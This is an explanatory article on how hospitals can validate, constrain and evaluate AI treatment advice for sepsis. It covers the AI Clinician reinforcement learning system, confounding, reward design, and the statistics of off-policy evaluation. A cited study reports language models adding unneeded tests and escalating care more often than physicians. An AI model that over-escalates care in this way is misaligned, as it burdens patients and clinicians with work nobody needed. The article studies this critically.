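# Unconventional treatment advice from medical AI for critically ill patients: how to validate it, when to override it and what regulators require

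## Why an AI system may advise unusual treatment in intensive care

Intensive care units treat patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Monitors track heart rate, blood pressure and breathing continuously, machines can take over the work of the lungs or kidneys, and doctors revise the treatment many times a day. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built software that uses these measurements to recommend treatment. This is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Some of the advice is unconventional, meaning that it departs from guidelines or from what most clinicians would do for the same patient. Such advice may be better than current care or it may be dangerous, and a doctor often cannot tell which from the advice alone. Most of the research concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition for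 which the best treatment remains unsettled.

### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for treating it, estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Doctors grade the organ failure with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which adds up points for failing organs, and a higher total means a sicker patient. A rise of two points or more in someone with a suspected infection meets the usual definition of sepsis.

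Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis. Blood vessels widen and respond poorly to the signals that normally narrow them, so blood pressure drops and tissues receive too little blood. Doctors guide treatment by the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. A healthy reading of 120 over 80 corresponds to a mean of about 93 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). For septic shock, the initial target in the 2026 guideline is 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over.

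Intravenous fluid raises blood pressure by giving the heart more to pump. The October 2026 review *Sepsis* gives the usual starting volume as at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. But only about half of patients respond to fluid, and too much can do harm, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The other main treatment is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Norepinephrine (noradrenaline) is the usual first choice. *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* lists abnormal heart rhythms and poor blood supply to the limbs and gut among its dangers. If blood pressure stays low, doctors often add vasopressin, which narrows vessels through a different mechanism and lets them use less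 norepinephrine.

This evidence does not establish a single treatment protocol. Two trials of fluid treatment after the first hours, CLOVERS and CLASSIC, compared restrictive strategies with others and found no significant difference in deaths. Two large trials of vasopressin, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that it reduces the need for norepinephrine but did not show that it reduces deaths overall, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. A trial's average result can hide the fact that some patients would have done better on one strategy than on the other. Developers of treatment software hope to identify those patients.

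### Predicting is not recommending

Most machine learning models in intensive care predict how likely a patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis or die. In *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja describe a model that forecasts a high chance that a patient will need a ventilator within six hours. The doctor must still decide whether to step up other breathing support, adjust sedation or turn the patient face down. Similarly, when a model forecasts low blood pressure, the doctor must decide whether to give fluids, a vasopressor or both.

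Software that recommends treatment must do more than forecast accurately. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) makes this point about software for managing heart pumps, and it applies equally to drugs. A model may correctly predict that patients on high doses of norepinephrine often die. This does not mean a lower dose would save them, because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. The severity of illness affects both the treatment and the outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding.

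### How the AI Clinician arrived at its advice

The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. It is old for this field and has drawn heavy criticism, but Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) still used it as their "flagship example" in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (three of these five researchers had helped to build it). Its construction is also simple enough to follow from start to finish.

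The system uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that seeks the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. A game-playing program can learn this way by trial and error over millions of games, but nobody can let software try out doses on critically ill people. As Sabounchi and colleagues explain, almost all reinforcement learning in intensive care therefore uses records of what doctors did.

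Komorowski's team used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital. They trained versions of the model on four-fifths of the records and used the rest to choose among them. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks, and described each block by 48 variables such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called "states". The model treats all patients in the same state as interchangeable.

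The team divided vasopressor doses and fluid volumes into five levels each, from none through four rising amounts, which gave 25 possible treatment combinations in each block. The top levels were more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or its equivalent. For each state and each combination, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next block.

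The last ingredient was the reward, a score of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. Nothing that happened on the way, such as a better blood pressure, earned any points. With these pieces one can calculate the value of any policy, that is, any rule that says which treatment to give in each patient state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

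Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected score for a patient in state $s$ under policy $\pi$, $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses treatment $a$, and $T(s',s,a)$ is the probability, estimated from counts, that the patient then moves to state $s'$. $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching $s'$. The team set the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99, which reduces later rewards slightly, so survival 17 blocks ahead counts as about 84 points instead of 100. The algorithm starts with a random policy, calculates these values, and switches every state to the treatment with the highest value. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

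An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead away from usual practice. Suppose that doctors gave a low vasopressor dose to 80% of the patients in a given state, and 70% of those patients survived. The other 20% received a higher dose, and 78% of them survived. If survival scores 100 points and death −100, then ignoring the discount and any later choices, the low dose is worth 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 100 = 40 points and the higher dose 56. Reinforcement learning would therefore recommend the higher dose, whereas software that imitated doctors would recommend the low dose because most patients received it.

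The system is meant to disagree with the majority in such cases, since it would add nothing if it always agreed. But the eight-point difference in survival might have nothing to do with the drug. The patients on the higher dose may have been less ill in some way that the 48 variables missed, or there may have been very few of them. Small numbers are a real concern with a grid this fine. The training records contain at most about 246,000 four-hour blocks, and 750 states times 25 treatments makes 18,750 combinations, so the average combination has at most about 13 blocks and many have far fewer. With so little data, the treatment that scores best out of 25 will often do so by chance.

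The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The team applied it to a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. Patients there had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the system's advice. The system therefore differed from doctors in a consistent direction, which some specialists already favoured because they feared overloading patients with fluid.

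### Language models depart from practice for other reasons

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can also produce unusual medical advice, but usually without calculating which treatment saved more patients. In *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, Weisenthal (2025) distinguishes choosing a treatment from producing a fitting reply, and argues that imitating text may be useful but cannot by itself solve the first problem. Developers train current models on more than imitation, but the extra training mostly rewards answers that graders approve or that a program can check, rather than answers that improve patients' survival at 90 days.

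Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues compared the cost of care recommended by AI systems and by physicians in a study in *NEJM AI*. They gave 24 AI systems 200 real, de-identified notes from outpatient and emergency visits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Each system wrote its own care plans, and the researchers priced the tests and referrals in them at 2026 Medicare rates. The physicians' plans averaged $97 per visit. The 20 general-purpose models' plans averaged $314, with individual models ranging from $209 to $599, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026).

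Diagnostic tests made up about half of the gap ($176 against $71). The physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the model, often a standard panel of blood tests. Systems built specifically for medicine were no more conservative than general chatbots. Instructions to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it.

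The researchers liken the pattern to defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The comparison seems to describe the output fairly, but the cause must be different, because a model does not order tests to avoid being sued. One plausible cause is that medical writing mentions many possible tests but seldom records a decision to leave a patient alone. Some of the extra orders were also good care, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans included guideline-backed orders that the physician had left out.

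None of these patients were in intensive care, and ordering an unneeded thyroid test is a very different decision from doubling a dose of norepinephrine. Models also differ in how readily they escalate care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians on whether a patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or have further tests, and most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than the physicians did. Qwen2.5-32B, however, escalated less than several other models when the question was whether to recommend self-care, and its advice did substantially more harm on some altered versions of the cases. The unusualness of a language model's advice is therefore weak evidence of anything. When a reinforcement learning system departs from usual treatment, its advice is at least based on a set of outcomes that someone can check.

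### How far from practice is the advice?

Unconventional advice varies widely, so it helps to ask how many comparable patients have already had the treatment. The mildest kind falls within the range of current practice but differs from the average.

Usual practice varies more than an outsider might expect. Guidelines before the 2026 edition suggested adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* describes an intensive care unit that adds it above 0.1 if blood pressure is still too low. If software recommended vasopressin at 0.12, the advice would look routine in that unit but early in a hospital that followed the older guidelines. The 2026 edition also downgraded its preference for starting with norepinephrine over vasopressin from a recommendation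 to a conditional suggestion, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency physicians.

Doctors choose different doses even when the patient and the information are identical. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors individually in a simulated ward. Before showing any AI advice, they asked each doctor to set the next hour's fluid and norepinephrine doses for the same six patients. The doses varied widely, and the spread seemed to depend on the case. Doctors were more cautious with both treatments for a patient who had infected, leaky heart valves. The task may explain some of the variation, since these doctors normally set a target blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose. Still, AI advice that differs from the average doctor's dose may match what several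 competent colleagues would have chosen.

Much of the AI Clinician's advice was mild in this way. In the second set of records, patients received very close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and very close to the recommended fluid dose about 36% of the time.

Advice to give a treatment that rarely appears in the records is a more serious departure. Only a few doctors have given the treatment to similar patients, perhaps for unrecorded reasons, and any estimate of its effect depends on those few cases. Komorowski's team limited the system to treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often, excluding any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times. That rule keeps out the most unusual advice, but five occurrences are still very few to base a dose on.

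An AI system may also recommend a treatment that no doctor in the records gave to a comparable patient. Past data cannot support such advice, so any case for it has to come from physiology, assumptions built into the model, or a new trial. The AI Clinician's builders prevented it from recommending treatments untried for a given patient state. But a system that fits a smooth curve through past doses can extend the curve beyond them, and a language model can output any dose.

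Whether a treatment is unusual depends on which patients count as comparable. A high vasopressor dose is ordinary in deep shock but reckless for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure, a case Festor and colleagues used as an example of unsafe advice. A series of doses can also be new even if each dose in it has been given before. With 25 choices in each of 18 time blocks, more than 10²⁵ courses of treatment are possible, and the Boston records contain at most 17,083.

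### The mysterious oracle

Doctors who receive advice of any of these kinds will compare it with what they would have done themselves. This catches many errors, but a real improvement and a harmful mistake can look alike to an expert, because both depart from what experience suggests. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Developers build these systems to improve on current care, so some of the advice has to differ from what the team would ordinarily do. That advice may lead to better outcomes on average and still be wrong for a particular patient, and it may come with no explanation.

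The researchers faced the same difficulty when designing their experiment. They needed some advice to be plainly unsafe, so they chose extreme doses that most clinicians would think inappropriate and had independent specialists check them. They concede that sepsis treatment has no agreed right answer and that an unusually high or low dose might suit some patients. Their test therefore shows whether doctors can spot advice that other doctors would reject, but not whether they would recognise good advice that nobody had thought of before.

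An explanation from the system may not help much either. In the earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, several doctors said that the variables given as reasons for a dose did not seem physiologically plausible. A real pattern that software finds in thousands of records will probably look implausible to clinicians if none of them has noticed it before, but so will a pattern that is only noise. Doctors cannot tell a harmful dose from a safe one by the tone of the advice, because the system presents both with equal confidence, which Festor and colleagues compare to the hallucinations of language models. A doctor who rejects all advice that looks wrong will miss any real improvements as well as avoiding the mistakes, and will follow the system only when it agrees with what they had already decided.

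## Checking what the system was trained to achieve and what it could see

A doctor who cannot judge an unusual dose can still find out how the system came to recommend it. Four design choices matter most: the reward the system was trained to maximize, the patient data it receives, the length of its time step, and the treatments it can choose from. A hospital can ask the developer about all four before using the system on patients.

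Much of the published argument about these choices is several years old and concerns the AI Clinician. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized its design in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system's builders replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), stressing that it was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for patients. The dispute still matters because later systems copied the design. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) still use four-hour blocks, 48 variables and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*.

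### The reward

The developer should be able to state exactly what the system was rewarded for in training, when it received each reward, and how large each reward was. "It optimises patient outcomes" is too vague, and a blend of several scores is also a bad answer if nobody can justify the weights.

Jeter's team objected to rewarding the AI Clinician only for patient survival. Doctors use fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours, so a system that isn't rewarded for the correction may never learn how these treatments and blood pressure are related. To see what such a system would recommend, the team rebuilt it from the records of 5,366 patients with sepsis who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, but the rebuilt system recommended no treatment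 during that period.

Komorowski and colleagues refused to draw any conclusion from one patient and a different model. They said the patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggested unusual circumstances. They also defended the reward, noting that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets and that some treatments had improved a short-term measurement but worsened survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

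Survival is closer to what patients want than a blood pressure reading is, but it is a poor training signal because the system gets only one result after up to 18 blocks and must work out how much each dose contributed. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a survival reward with one for correcting blood pressure and found that the blood pressure reward produced advice closer to what doctors did. How unconventional a system's advice is therefore depends partly on the reward its developer chose before training.

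The two rewards also lead to different errors. A system rewarded only for survival may leave low blood pressure untreated for hours, or give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. A system rewarded for blood pressure may keep raising the dose to reach a target in a patient whose organs are already working well.

Tan's team tried to capture more of what doctors value. They used a language model to grade the patient's course in 25,370 intensive care stays, based on the discharge summaries, from 1 (a rapid death, possibly avoidable) to 5 (a good recovery). Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries. The model's grades matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's (weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then fitted a reward that gave more points to the better-graded stays, and trained otherwise identical systems on this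 reward, on survival alone, and on two rewards built from severity scores.

Patients whose treatment was closer to a system's advice died less often, and this link was about equally strong for the notes-based and survival-based systems. Closer agreement with the notes-based system was also linked to more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, and these links were stronger than for the other systems. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

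These are associations, and the grades contain judgements that a hospital should examine before accepting them. For example, a patient who survives but leaves for hospice care will usually score 3. The fitted reward also penalised higher doses in less severely ill patients. That may be good medicine, or it may have happened because patients who receive high doses tend to do badly whatever the drug does.

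### What the system could see

Because doctors treat the sickest patients most intensively, confounding by severity can make a helpful drug look harmful. The invented figures below show how this happens among 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (400) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Less ill (600) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
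| All (1,000) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 135 of 600 (22.5%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups. But 40% of treated patients died, against 22.5% of untreated patients, because three-quarters of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with only a sixth of the untreated ones. Software given only the overall figures in the bottom row will advise against the drug, while software that can tell the groups apart will compare patients within each group and recommend it. At these rates, treating everyone would lead to 260 deaths, compared with 330 if nobody were treated.

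More data does not remove confounding. If every number in the table were a hundred times larger, the percentages would be the same, so "we trained it on a hundred thousand patients" does not address the problem. A good answer lists the factors that lead doctors to give the treatment, identifies which of them are missing from the data, and estimates how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn the result. The E-value, discussed later, is one such estimate.

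The bias can also make higher doses look better than they are, because many deaths follow low doses when doctors withdraw treatment from dying patients.

Severity scores capture some of what doctors respond to, but a lot is missing. Tan's team chose their 48 variables to match the standard set in earlier sepsis research. The list has vital signs, laboratory results, urine output and the SOFA score. The following are absent from that list, from hospital records, or from both:

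- The source of the infection, and when someone dealt with it. If a surgeon drains an abscess and the patient recovers, the system will credit whatever dose of vasopressor was running at the time.
- The time of the first antibiotic dose. Jeter's team named this as one reason why a plot of deaths against doses cannot show whether the advice is good.
- What the doctor saw and felt at the bedside, such as cold, mottled skin or swollen legs.
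- Fluid lost through sweat and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that software may call for more fluid because of such gaps while the clinician is looking at a waterlogged patient.
- The plan for the patient. A head injury can justify a higher blood pressure target, and a decision to give comfort care changes the purpose of every dose.

The developer may also have left out something the hospital does record. Tan's list includes the patient's current vasopressor dose only indirectly, through the SOFA score. A mean pressure of 65 is reassuring without a vasopressor but not on a high dose of norepinephrine.

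Confounding by severity is likely to make the system advise too little treatment for the sickest patients. The 2021 study of rewards found that crude grouping, which puts dissimilar patients in the same state, can also bias the advice towards doing nothing. Jeter's team suspected a similar bias in the AI Clinician. They pointed to a comparison in the original publication, in which a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of 500 versions of the model.

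The builders replied that the scoring method discards every patient who received a drug, so it scored the no-drug policy on only the healthiest patients. They are probably right, but this means the scoring method is itself confounded by severity. They also pointed out that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, whereas a system that had learned that the drugs were harmful would have recommended less. This is a fair answer for the average patient, but it does not settle what happens to the sickest, because the average dose can rise when many mildly ill patients get a small dose. According to the builders, most of the recommended doses were low, under 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

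### The time step

Vasopressors act almost at once, but the AI Clinician summarizes patient data in four-hour blocks, which are too long to capture such rapid changes. Jeter's team described how this can mislead the system. Suppose a patient's blood pressure collapses, the doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one block. The summary then shows a normal average pressure and a vasopressor. The system may then learn that patients with normal pressure should get the drug.

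Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the four-hour step was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. They defended the advice itself, arguing that giving low doses to more patients, including some who are not in shock, was a reasonable strategy, and cited a trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment had improved control of shock. They may be right, but the flaw Jeter's team described would lead to much the same advice, so no one can tell from the advice alone whether the system found a better treatment or misread the order of events. The coarse step does not explain everything, since Jeter's rebuilt system used one-hour steps and still left low blood pressure untreated.

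A hospital should ask how long each time step is, why the developer chose that length, and whether the measurements in each step were taken before the treatment they are supposed to explain. Developers often say they chose four hours because the AI Clinician did, but that is a bad reason.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested the convention, which nearly all the earlier studies they reviewed had followed. They divided the records of 18,377 intensive care stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and trained systems on each version by the same procedure. They paired the measurements in one step with the treatment in the next, which avoids the mix-up that Jeter's team described. They also converted each system's advice to the other step lengths so that they could compare all the systems on the same records. On a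 scale from 0 to 100, which roughly represents the percentage of patients who survive, the doctors' own treatment scored 94.1.

On one-hour records, the systems with one-hour, two-hour and eight-hour steps scored 95.8, 96.3 and 93.3. The four-hour system scored highest, at 97.6, but that estimate carried only as much information as about 26 equally weighted patients, out of roughly 2,750 in the test set. On four-hour records, all four systems scored between 94.4 and 94.9. A second training method, which estimated doctors' habits with a neural network, gave no consistent ranking. The error ranges overlap so much that the scores hardly distinguish the systems. Sun and Tang favour one-hour or two-hour steps, mainly because those systems were the most stable.

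There may also be harm that such a comparison cannot detect. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used simulators, including one of patients with diabetes, to observe what happens when software treats virtual patients. Systems trained on data resampled into fixed time intervals did significantly worse once they ran live. The researchers propose three reasons: the resampled data describe sequences of events that never happened, the system learns a false picture of how quickly things change, and its errors compound.

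Standard retrospective evaluation could miss the damage. A later version of the work, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, explains that the test data usually have the same artificial intervals as the training data. Sun and Tang's test records have them too. The results are for diabetes, not sepsis, and the effect may be smaller in intensive care. A developer can check by testing the system on records that keep their original times.

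### The treatments the system may choose

The hospital needs to know what each dose level means in millilitres and micrograms. The AI Clinician's top fluid level began at about 530 millilitres in four hours. Sun and Tang's top level begins at 500 millilitres an hour, or 2,000 in four hours. Neither level has an upper limit. An instruction to give the highest level of fluid could therefore mean very different volumes to the nurse setting the pump.

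A short list of options also omits distinctions that matter in treatment. Tan's team converted five vasopressors into equivalent doses of norepinephrine, so their system cannot recommend adding vasopressin specifically. They counted blood products as fluid, so it cannot recommend blood for a patient who is bleeding. No option covers antibiotics or surgery, so when the problem is an undrained abscess, the system can only recommend some amount of fluid and vasopressor.

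The developer should also say how many similar patients received each recommended treatment. To reassure critics, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the AI Clinician's 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had.

They also simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' usual treatment. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% did. This match shows that the model reproduces average results under ordinary care. It is weak evidence that the model can predict the results of treatments doctors seldom gave, which are the ones that unconventional advice recommends.

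### Looking for advice that is plainly dangerous

A developer can also define unacceptable decisions in advance and count how often the system makes them. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI Clinician's builders did this with safety engineers. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four unsafe decisions. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

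| Unsafe decision | Definition (pressures in mmHg) | How often doctors made it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving low blood pressure untreated | Mean pressure below 55; no vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high blood pressure | Mean pressure above 95; more than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient who probably lacks it | Mean pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 53.8% |
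| Maximum fluid for an overloaded patient | Mean pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated; more than 240 ml an hour | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made three of these mistakes less often than doctors did. For the third in the table, withholding fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Doctors made unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 time points (about 2.2%), compared with 20,079 for the original system and 18,929 for the retrained one, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

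That is a modest improvement for a system that was explicitly penalized for unsafe recommendations. A penalty makes the system less likely to recommend a dose but does not rule it out, and nearly 19,000 unsafe recommendations remained. If a hospital regards a dose as unacceptable, it should ask for a fixed limit that the software cannot cross. However, a fixed limit will also block an extreme dose for the rare patient for whom it is right.

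The doctors' figures suggest that some of these patients existed. Doctors left more than half of the very low pressures untreated, and the patients concerned tended to have milder organ failure and lower lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). Festor and colleagues think doctors may have knowingly accepted a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the patient in Jeter's plot was less unusual than the AI Clinician's developers had suggested.

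The team also estimated the value of each policy: 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for doctors. They concluded that making the system safer had reduced its performance only slightly. On the AI Clinician's original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survived. A value of 0 would mean that half of them died, but the real death rate in the Boston records was 22.5%. These values are much harder to believe than the count of unsafe decisions.

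Counting bad decisions in old records only covers situations that happened to occur. Ren and Liao (2026) instead alter a patient's measurement, such as lactate, and check whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that sepsis guidelines would suggest. Their paper, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, was presented at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November. They use "toxic mimicry" to mean that software copies a harmful pattern from the records it learned from. Their example is the withdrawal of treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, which is proper for someone who is dying but could kill a patient who might recover.

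Ren and Liao tested two systems. One, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. The other, which they had trained with safeguards against confounding and against treatments rare in the data, responded as the guidelines would suggest. The first system plausibly learned its behaviour from cases of comfort care, since lactate often rises in dying patients while doctors reduce treatment. According to Ren and Liao, standard measures cannot detect this failure, because those measures give higher scores to systems that resemble the recorded care.

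Hospitals could run this kind of test, because it needs only access to the system and a set of altered cases. The test is less decisive for unconventional advice, because it counts any departure from the guideline as an error. Doctors adjust vasopressor doses mainly according to blood pressure, and lactate can rise for reasons that more vasopressor will not fix, such as liver failure. If a system moves the dose against the guideline, the developer should have to explain why and support the explanation with outcomes from comparable patients.

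## Estimating from past records whether the advice would have helped

A system can pass all of these checks and still give bad advice, so a hospital also needs an estimate of how patients would fare if doctors followed it. Past records cannot show this directly, because each patient received only one course of treatment. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how a new treatment policy would perform from records of patients treated under a different one. Hospitals most need these methods for unconventional advice, but that is where they are least reliable, though they work tolerably well when the new policy resembles usual practice.

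### Weighting the patients whose treatment matched

The most common approach, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight. Patients whose doctors did roughly what the system would have done count for a lot, and the others count for little or nothing. The weight is a product with one factor per time step:

$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

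Here $a_{i,t}$ is the treatment that patient $i$ received at step $t$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the patient's state at that step. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If only one doctor in ten gives the recommended treatment in some state, each patient who received it counts as ten.

Weighted importance sampling then averages the outcomes $R_i$ (say, 1 for survival and 0 for death) using these weights:

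$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted records do:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights this is simply the number of patients. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

Here is an invented example with five patients and a fixed rule, meaning a policy that allows exactly one treatment in each state.

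| Patient | Recorded treatment | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Differed from the rule at least once | 0 | Irrelevant |
| 4 | Matched at the only decision, where half of doctors would have matched | 1/0.5 = 2 | Died |
| 5 | Matched at three such decisions | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | Survived |

The estimated survival is (2 × 0 + 8 × 1)/10, or 80%. The effective sample size is 10²/(2² + 8²) = 100/68, or about 1.5 patients. If patient 4 had lived and patient 5 had died, the estimate would have been 20%.

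A simpler version of the method divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. In this example it gives 8/5, a survival rate of 160%. It is right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be absurd. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on sepsis records with a scale from −100 to 100 and got estimates that were wrong by many orders of magnitude. The weighted version has some bias, but its estimates stay within the possible range.

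### Few patients match unconventional advice

Suppose a fixed rule agrees with the doctor's choice half the time at each of 12 steps, independently. The chance that a patient's record matches the rule at every step is 0.5¹², so a hospital with 10,000 records would have about 2 that match. At 80% agreement the chance is 0.8¹², and about 690 records would match. The hospital would therefore have far fewer patients on whom to evaluate a rule that departs from doctors' choices more often.

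Much the same happens with real records. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy similar to the AI Clinician and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Their records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter record has fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy could differ. Even a rule that always picked the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

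A larger dataset does not necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, evaluated one policy on 44,894 patients and got an effective sample size of 93.6. That is 0.21% of the patients, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was about 980 trillion.

The few patients whose treatment matched the policy may also be unrepresentative. In one of Gottesman's comparisons, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. As with the AI Clinician's no-drug result, only untreated patients kept any weight, and they were less ill to begin with. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a more dangerous case, a policy that withholds treatment only from critically ill patients. Doctors hardly ever do that, so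 the sickest patients, including most of those who died, get weights close to zero. The policy then scores well because those deaths barely count in the evaluation.

To avoid weights of exactly zero, Komorowski's team evaluated a softened version of the AI Clinician that gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment the remaining 1%. But if the other 24 treatments share that 1% evenly, a single mismatch still makes a patient's weight roughly 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal. Gottesman and colleagues suggest going further and evaluating policies that offer several treatments with appreciable probabilities and leave the choice to the doctor.

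On the second set of records, the AI Clinician scored a median of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. A rough calculation suggests that the AI Clinician's score is too high. Hospital mortality in those records was 16.4%. At the end of a full 72-hour record, survival counts as about 84 points after discounting, and death as about −84. The doctors should therefore score about (0.836 − 0.164) × 84, or 56, which is close to the reported figure. A score of 84.5 would mean that practically every patient survives. Better dosing may well save some people with sepsis, but not nearly all of them. Gottesman's group found a similar problem in their own work, where their model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70 on a scale where 50 already meant no deaths.

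The doctors' probabilities, on the bottom of the fraction, are also estimates. Komorowski's team re-estimated them 500 times from different groupings of the patients, and the AI Clinician's lower bound stayed above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of these versions. The grouping can also change the advice itself. Gottesman's team sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point, and the later runs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. Runs with 200 groups agreed with that same first run on 14%. A hospital can therefore infer little about one run from another's good score, and it should insist that the developer evaluate the exact version on sale.

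### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights altogether. It trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from a patient's state and the treatment given, assuming that the new policy makes every later decision. The training starts from the ends of the records, where the outcome is known, and works backwards by repeatedly fitting the model to this target:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{new}}(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

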